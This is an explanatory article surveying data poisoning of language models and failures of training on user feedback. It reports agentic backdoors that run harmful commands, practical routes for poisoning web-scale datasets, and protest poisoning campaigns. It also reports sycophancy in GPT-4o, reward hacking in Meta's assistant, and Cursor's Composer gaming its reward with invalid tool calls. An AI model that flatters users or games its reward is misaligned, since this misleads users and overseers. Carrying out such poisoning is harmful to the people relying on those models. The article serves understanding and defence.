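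Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that a harmful backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. When a trigger was present, the agents could run a harmful command on the user's computer. With the more effective of two triggers, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The other trigger's figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

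These rates would be lower if the agent had only one attempt at each prompt. This experiment also used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. The attack still sometimes succeeded on the largest model when poison made up 0.0005% of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents. Larger models were more vulnerable, but all three models trained on the same amount of data, so the results don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents mattered.

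### Does the number matter, or the share?

Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it does little to undo what a model has learned to do when the trigger appears. But clean text contains many true statements about common subjects, and these can counteract a false claim about one of them. This difference might explain why the number of poisoned examples matters in some experiments and their share of the training data matters in others.

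Consider a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples that share a certain context, such as a trigger or a question about the capital of France, and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. The probability of the planted answer is then

$$P(\text{planted answer} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c}$$

For a trigger that never occurs in clean text, $n_c$ is zero and the probability is 100%, no matter how much other text the model is trained on. If 250 false statements about France's capital compete with 10,000 true ones, the probability is about 2.4%, and doubling the clean data cuts it to about 1.2%. On this view, the effect of poison depends on its share of the examples with the same context, provided there are enough of those examples for the model to learn the pattern.

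One of Souly and colleagues' experiments supports this. They had taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, although more than 9,800 of the 10,000 training examples were clean. They then trained it on examples that contradicted this habit by answering German questions in English. About 100 of these were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate below 30%. Unrelated clean data can also remove a backdoor if it comes after the poison, but much more slowly, taking about 100,000 examples in the Llama model.

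Experiments with false facts support the same conclusion. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% of the time when half were false, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were false. Because the total amount of text was fixed, the number of false statements rose with their share, so these results don't separate the effects of the two.

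Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the models assigned the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability, close to an even split. When the errors were random, the largest of the four models assigned the correct solution 59%, and the smaller ones showed no preference for it. A model can therefore be about as likely to produce a consistent false answer as the true one when both are equally common in its training data.

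True facts learned in earlier training seem to offer less protection against false statements that contradict them. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight pretrained models on false statements about national capitals, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. With 1,000 statements per fact, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. With 500, two of the smaller models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the models had presumably seen the common facts more often in pretraining. The simple frequency formula does not explain this. Recent training may outweigh older training, but neither study tested that directly.

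The amount of poison needed also depends on how researchers measure success. Tian and Rizoiu had their models answer yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a capital from eight cards. After training on 1,000 false statements per fact, the models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. But some choices switched even though the model still preferred the true capital when tested directly. With 500 statements, this happened in 26 of the 63 games in which poisoning switched the smallest model's choice from the true capital to the false one.

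### When clean data helps the attacker

*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in an agent, using different amounts of poisoned and clean data. A run counted as successful if the attack had a success rate of at least 90%. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, as in Souly and colleagues' study, but the minimum was several times higher. This suggests that 250 is not a universal threshold, because the number needed depends on the behaviour, the model, the training method and the definition of success.

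The share of poisoned examples affected how well a backdoor stayed hidden. When at least half the examples were clean, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors activated on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With less clean data, the agent was more likely to misbehave without the trigger, which someone might notice.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits. The training data included 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all wrongly labelled as 7. When the researchers put the same patch on other digits, the network classified them as 7 in 9.8% of cases. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

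A simple regression model can explain the effect. Suppose the network predicts the planted answer with strength $a + b$, where $a$ comes from the kind of task and $b$ from the trigger. In the poisoned examples, task and trigger always occur together, so any values with $a + b = 1$ fit the data, and training may attribute most of the prediction to the task. To also fit clean examples of the same task without the trigger, the model needs $a = 0$ and therefore $b = 1$, so it learns to rely on the trigger alone.

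The same happened in language models. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on number lists written by a copy of itself that had instructions to answer in German. Only the poisoned requests mentioned the name Michael. When 30% of the 30,000 lists were poisoned, the trained model answered in German 58.7% of the time if a later question mentioned Michael. It never did so when all or none of the lists were poisoned. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect and could weaken it.

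Therefore, neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough to measure risk. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), for example, the attack's success rose with the share of poison in the fine-tuning data. Adding clean data helps most when it contradicts the planted behaviour. A developer can counter a false claim with true statements on the same subject. Countering a backdoor requires examples that pair the trigger with the correct response, which are hard to write without knowing the trigger.

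### General damage and rare cases

An attacker who wants to make a model worse overall has to affect much more than one context. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the resulting language models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

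$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The constants $C$ and $a$ varied with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues proved that if the training problem is smooth and has a single well-defined best solution nearby, the exponent $a$ should normally be 2. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. The values of $a$ in their experiments were not whole numbers, so they looked for a mechanism that could explain this.

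Their answer involves rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. A learner can limit the influence of such examples by clipping them, much as the median limits the influence of extreme readings. Stricter clipping keeps out more poison but also loses more of the genuine information. In a simplified regression model, Halder and colleagues calculated the damage that remains with the best possible compromise. Let $q$ describe how quickly extreme values become rarer, with the probability of a value above $t$ equal to $t^{-q}$. The damage then grows as

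$$\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)} \text{ when clean data are scarce,} \qquad \varepsilon^{2-2/q} \text{ when they are ample}$$

Clean data are scarce when the learner has only a few clean examples for each feature of the data. A single poisoned example can then dominate a feature, and $\varepsilon$ determines only how many features are affected. When every feature has many clean examples, they dilute the poisoned ones. With $q = 2$, reducing the poisoned share by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 if clean data are scarce, and by a factor of 100 if they are ample. Even a large dataset may contain few clean examples of a rare language or an unusual disease.

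The calculation is exact only for the simplified model. Halder and colleagues connect it to language models through assumptions they have not yet proved, and they used larger shares of poisoned data than most backdoor studies.

### Learners that never stop

Each update to a self-learning system is a new opportunity for an attacker to poison it and for the operator to recover. Whether the damage lasts depends largely on whether the attacks continue. If a system estimates a quantity by averaging all the batches it has received, and an attacker shifts $K$ of $T$ batches by $s$, the estimate is off by $Ks/T$. If the attacks stop, this error shrinks toward zero as clean batches arrive. If the attacker keeps shifting 10% of all batches by 5, the estimate stays off by 0.5 however long the system runs.

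*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) proves similar results for learners that receive a series of tasks and limit how far each one can change the model. If an attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks and shifts the data in a consistent direction, no method of this kind can guarantee that the model approaches the right answer, because the learner cannot distinguish the attack from a real change in the world. If the poison is limited in size and its errors cancel out on average, it only slows learning.

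For a fixed number of attacks, Hu and Duan designed a defence that compares successive updates and discards the two most recent ones when the change looks abnormal. With this defence, the remaining squared error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{K^2}{T}$$

The averaging example shows where this comes from. To avoid false alarms over a longer run, the defence raises its alarm threshold in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so an attacker can shift a batch by about that much undetected. With $K$ attacks, the estimate is off by about $K\sqrt{T}/T = K/\sqrt{T}$, which gives a squared error of about $K^2/T$. Doubling the number of attacks can therefore quadruple the squared error, and the learner may need four times as many tasks to bring it back to the same level.

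If a learner gives more weight to recent data, a single attack does more damage at first but less in the long run. Suppose each new batch counts for 10% of the estimate. Shifting one batch by 10 moves the estimate by 1, but almost none of that error remains after 100 clean batches. In an equally weighted average, the same attack on the hundredth batch moves the estimate by only 0.1, but half of that error remains after another 100 clean batches. Giving recent data more weight does not help against an attacker who keeps poisoning new batches.

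Hu and Duan tested their defence on two image collections, each divided into 100 tasks, ten of which they poisoned at random. The defence detected every attack. On the first collection, accuracy stayed close to that of a model that had not been attacked, while unprotected models learned more slowly. Accuracy remained fairly stable during the attacks, so it gave little warning on its own. The proof of the $K^2/T$ limit covers only linear models, attacks on labels and a correct answer that never changes. In practice the correct answer often changes. For example, a flower seller's model with this defence might mistake the surge in orders before Valentine's Day for an attack and discard it.

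## Can outsiders get poisoned data into real training sets?

In the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, the researchers themselves added the documents to the training data. An outsider would have to publish such documents somewhere and hope that a developer collects them and fails to filter them out. News reports about AI poisoning often don't distinguish between whether someone published poisoned material, whether it entered a training set, and whether it changed a model.

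Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put the writer first. Everything on the page was false, but leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live web search rather than training, because a day is far too short for a developer to collect a page, train a large model on it and release the result. In live search, software fetches pages when a user asks a question and adds them to the prompt. A false page can then change the answer without changing the model's weights, and it has no effect once the search stops returning it.

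### Datasets that change after someone has checked them

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) look for ways an outsider could be sure of getting material into a widely used dataset, and describe two weak points.

One method targets image collections such as LAION-400M. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, these contain web addresses and captions but not the images. Each developer downloads the images later, sometimes after several years. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put different images at the old addresses. In 2023, controlling 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets studied would have cost less than $60 a year.

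The researchers bought a few expired domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections. They counted the requests but supplied no images. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) and trained a model on it. The model mislabelled a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases.

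The second weak point is the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia regularly publishes a copy of all its articles, and developers train on these copies. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but any that is present when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. This estimate does not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive users. Among the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

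They found no sign that anyone had used the first method. They searched two datasets for images that had changed on websites with new owners. The only match was a site whose new owner showed advertisements.

Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these codes. But the check rejects an image even if its owner has only resized it. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no hashes.

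For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until moderators have had time to correct it. They estimated that editors reverse about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the study does not report a fix.

### From a comment section to a training set

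Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for pretraining language models. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues (2026) asked whether someone could reach this much larger and more varied body of text by leaving comments on other people's websites. They split the chance of success into three parts:

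$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment survives extraction}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page survives filtering}} \approx 0.0013$$

The first number comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, 3.4% of which had a comment section. For the other two, the researchers used saved pages to avoid harming real websites. They replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging about 37 words, then processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3. Text extraction, which removes menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

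The pages then went through three filters. General rules on length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of them, a language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Overall, 5.5% of the pages passed, compared with 7.2% when they had their original comments. A short comment has little effect because the filters evaluate each page as a whole. The researchers also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but this made no significant difference.

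The overall probability is about 0.13%, or one page in 750. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than the whole Wikipedia portion of Dolma 3, but someone would have to comment on every page in the archive that has a comment section to reach that amount. The estimate may be too high for a single attempt. In a larger count of pages with comments, only 23% allowed posting without an account, and real websites may have spam protection that does not show up in a saved page. AI companies that use their own crawlers and filters could have higher or lower rates.

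Advertisements also place outsiders' content on many websites, but they did not prove to be a workable route for poisoning. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, the researchers found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that the text extraction could not read. The little text it did extract was not written by advertisers.

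### A planted preference, before and after instruction training

To test the effect of such comments, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes on web text that contained small amounts of poison, in the form of short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then gave the models new questions and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after the models were trained on clean examples to follow instructions.

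| Parameters | 0.001% poison: before | after | 0.1% poison: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest dose (0.001%), the poison's effect before instruction training grew with the size of the model. But the larger models were also trained on more text, so the largest was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The largest model's dose came to about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained.

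In the two largest models, instruction training removed about four-fifths or more of the effect. The few points that remained could be due to chance, since each pair of companies had only 20 test questions. This is reassuring about mild preferences, at least in small models trained this way, but not about every kind of poison. The backdoors that Hu, Hu and colleagues planted in agents survived later training on clean data.

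### What this means for the 250 documents

If 0.13% of attempts reach the final dataset, someone would have to try about 186,000 web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into it. Most of these pages have no comment section, so they would post about 6,300 comments. That is a lot of spam, but an organised campaign could manage it.

However, the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger averaged about 1,700 tokens each, while a planted comment had perhaps 50. Neither study tested whether 250 texts as short as the comments would create a backdoor.

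Gibberish, the kind of poison that works in small numbers, is also easier to remove. When Graf and colleagues had a language model reword the pages, as some developers do before training, the combination of a trigger and garbled text survived in only 1.2% of documents. At that rate, an attacker who needed 6,300 comments would instead need more than 500,000. A fluent claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but it would have to compete with everything else in the training data about the two companies.

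These obstacles are lower for some models than for others. Graf and colleagues note that when a language has little text online, an attacker needs less material to dominate the available text. Developers also make it easier for an attacker to prepare when they publish their data sources and filters, as the makers of Dolma 3 do.

### Artists' tools and Poison Fountain

Some people poison data openly, as a protest or to protect their work. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It alters images in ways that people barely notice but that distort what an image generator learns from them. In the developers' own experiments, fewer than 100 altered images corrupted how Stable Diffusion XL, a popular image generator, responded to a chosen prompt. The developers wanted to make training on unlicensed images more expensive, to give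 companies a reason to pay artists.

These experiments answer the third question only for models that the researchers trained themselves. Nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade made a commercial image generator worse. Developers may also be able to filter the images out. In 2025, another group of researchers announced LightShed, a tool that recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy in tests and could remove the changes.

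TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) describes a newer option for writers called ShieldFont, which a Brazilian design studio and a Danish type foundry created to give scrapers nonsense in place of an author's text. If a developer's filters discard the nonsense, it doesn't damage the model, but the author has still kept the text out of the training data, which would be a success for someone who mainly wants to avoid unpaid copying.

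Poison Fountain has a more radical aim. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the project, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data where AI companies' crawlers will find them. The data are computer code with logical errors and other bugs. A source told the news site The Register that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies. On their website, they call machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and say they want to damage it. According to Red Hot Cyber, they believe AI is already too widespread for regulation to work and that lobbying by the largest companies will weaken any rules.

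The project published poisoned data, but there is no public evidence that the data entered a training set or changed a model. Landymore notes that the project's success would depend on how many websites take part and whether companies can filter out the bad code. Faulty code is also diluted by an enormous amount of working code, and Krestnikov's results suggest that bugs with no common pattern are harder to learn than a consistent falsehood. Developers can also test code by running it, which they cannot do with an opinion about cars.

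### A false death in the search results

The Reddit group r/poisonai invents news stories for AI systems to repeat. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that the group, started in January, had 46,000 followers. One of its stories was that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a time, AI-generated answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo presented this as fact.

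Accounts of the incident differ on the cause. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed and regurgitated" the posts. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data", which leaves open whether the posts were in the model's training data.

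The evidence suggests that the answer came from live search. DuckDuckGo says Search Assist, the feature that produced it, scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short reply from them, with links to one or two sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said the feature had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the result. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, adds that DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, so it would not itself have trained one on the story.

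Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI. The site published an article repeating the story from r/poisonai, which made one invention look like two independent reports. Such a copy could also enter a future training set without the surrounding jokes that show human readers what the group is doing. There is no evidence that this has happened.

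Companies use similar methods to sell products. Reddit is one of the sources chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that peptide sellers had spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence AI answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning and this kind of marketing work in much the same way. Reddit told the publication that its new detection methods had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the group obvious satire.

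### Are the protests justified?

Among the campaigners, many artists object that companies trained AI on their work without permission or payment, while Poison Fountain's supporters fear the technology itself. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider hope that AI systems will become too unreliable to trust. People with no influence over AI companies or their regulators may see altering data as one of the few forms of pressure available to them.

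TechRadar also warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". A false answer about a drug or a death first misleads the person who asked, who may have had no part in using artists' work. Large companies can afford better filters than small developers, so a campaign aimed at the largest firms might do more harm to their smaller competitors. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content. Invented stories arguably add to that flood. Ford doubts that poisoning will drive companies away from Reddit, because its ordinary conversations are still so valuable to them.

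These objections apply less to Nightshade, which alters only the artist's own pictures. It affects developers who take those pictures without permission, and human viewers still see almost the same image, whereas a fabricated news report deceives anyone who believes it.

### Propaganda for machines

Governments and their supporters have an interest in what chatbots tell people. The most prominent case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that republish propaganda in many languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant mainly for search engines and AI crawlers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests.

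In a later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) put questions to four chatbots and found much less disinformation. In total, 5% of the answers repeated it and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers concluded that such references mostly appear when reliable sources have published little on a subject. This result is hard to compare with NewsGuard's, because NewsGuard asked specifically about false claims that the network had spread.

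Both studies examined the chatbots' answers but had no access to their training data. Some of the answers in NewsGuard's tests linked directly to the network's articles, which suggests that the chatbots found them through live search, as in the DuckDuckGo case. The network has published large amounts of propaganda, and some of it may well be in training sets, since crawlers collect pages from all over the web. To show that the propaganda changed a model, researchers would need to turn search off and compare the model with one trained on the same data without the network's pages, as Graf and colleagues did with their planted comments. For commercial models, only the developers have the data to do this.

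## What goes wrong when a system learns from its users' reactions?

Many developers train chatbots on users' ratings, accepted edits and other reactions. This gives users a more direct way to influence the training data than planting a false claim on a website, which a developer may never collect. Attackers can abuse this, but the training can also go wrong when ordinary users give feedback as the developer intended.

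### From a heart emoji to new weights

Users of Meta's AI assistant can put a heart, called a Love reaction, on any of its messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into training data. The team labelled each message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the team added more messages with hearts until they made up 10% of the million examples.

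They then trained a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation and estimates the probability $p$ that the latest message will get a heart. For a message with label $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

The label records a user's reaction, so the reward model learns to predict reactions, whether or not the messages are true.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the best-scoring answer more likely. Two other reward models, which Meta had trained on expert annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues varied the weight on hearts and tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

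| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, but the version that gave the most weight to heart reactions began to end conversations for no reason, sometimes saying goodbye in message after message. People often use a heart to close a pleasant chat, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have received one. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way the developers did not want.

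The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, since few people like being refused. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety score to offset the low scores.

### Why approval is a poor measure of correctness

Users often cannot check the answers to their questions. Nam, Salawa and Chandra point out in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) that a programmer may be frustrated by a correct response they don't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. A chatbot is called sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it should not.

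*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined how strongly people reward agreement in three datasets of choices between answers. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by only 10.6 percentage points in one dataset. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The preference for agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

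But when users made unjustified moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much a dataset rewards bad agreement therefore depends on whom the developer asks and how the developer asks them.

A preference that is weak on average can still have a large effect in training. Suppose one question in ten contains a mistaken belief. Users approve of 60% of answers that go along with the mistake and 50% of answers that correct it, and the other questions make no difference. A chatbot that always agrees then scores only one percentage point higher in overall approval than one that always corrects the mistake. But reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so on those questions it pushes towards agreement every time. Unless another reward counteracts this, the chatbot may learn to agree with nearly all the mistakes.

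Experiments with live chatbots also found that people like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more.

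Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one model under several sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model, which had no special instructions, and 8.7% for a very sycophantic version. People who discussed policy or worked on emails with these assistants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary model, which already agreed with users a good deal. The ratings came from different tasks than the accuracy scores, so they show that people disliked the accuracy-first version's manner, not that they preferred wrong facts.

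In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that everyday conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average when they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming someone's belief in a conspiracy against them. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

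Developers can replace users with an automated judge, but the judge may also reward inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness or played them down. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the instructions stressed those values. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how common it is.

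### Who gives feedback, and who does not

Most users never rate anything, and those who like an answer usually just carry on working. Nam and colleagues followed 372 Google programmers for nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 (0.6%) of their roughly 36,000 turns of conversation with a coding assistant.

The few users who rate answers may differ from the rest. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 answers satisfy the user. If users rate 0.5% of the answers that satisfy them and 5% of those that don't, the developer receives 45 positive and 50 negative ratings, although nine answers in ten were good. Meta's hearts have the opposite problem because they record only enthusiasm. They cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a person who uses the assistant for tax questions has little influence on a model trained on them.

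Product design also affects who responds. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback tools in 32 products. Common problems were hard-to-find buttons, unclear wording and no obvious benefit to the person giving feedback.

One alternative is to infer satisfaction from what users write next. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect sentiment in the programmers' follow-up messages. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, roughly 13 times as many as had a rating. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, partly because people need to write back when something is wrong. This method covers more turns than ratings do, but it still measures how users feel about an answer.

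### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

OpenAI had trained the model with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and introduced fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

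A simplified calculation shows how a new signal can have this effect. Let the total reward be

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on users' ratings. At $w = 0.2$ the flattering answer's total is 0.06 lower, so training discourages flattery. At $w = 0.4$ it is 0.08 higher, and the same procedure encourages it. The switch comes at a weight of about 0.29. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs contributed.

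Several checks missed the problem. Results looked good on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding and general chat, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who tried the new version liked it. However, the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which are close to the signal added in training, so a model trained to please users would tend to do well on it.

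The only warning came from some expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable A/B test. Its staff monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback, which had helped to cause the problem, also helped to reveal it once many more people were using the model.

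OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change should help with flattery that people tire of, but users who never discover that they were given bad advice may stay satisfied for years.

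### A coding model that changes every five hours

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, updates its model Composer much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in a March 2026 company blog post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle starts by collecting billions of tokens from real sessions. Software turns users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts the weights. The new version must pass a set of tests before it goes live. A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

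This speed makes training more reliable, because the reactions always concern the current version of the model or one very close to it, rather than an old one. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to keep working with the code, but an edit can also stay because nobody has noticed its security flaw.

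Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores, one of which was to make invalid tool calls. The model has to issue a tool call in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor's engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer received no penalty for it. The model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

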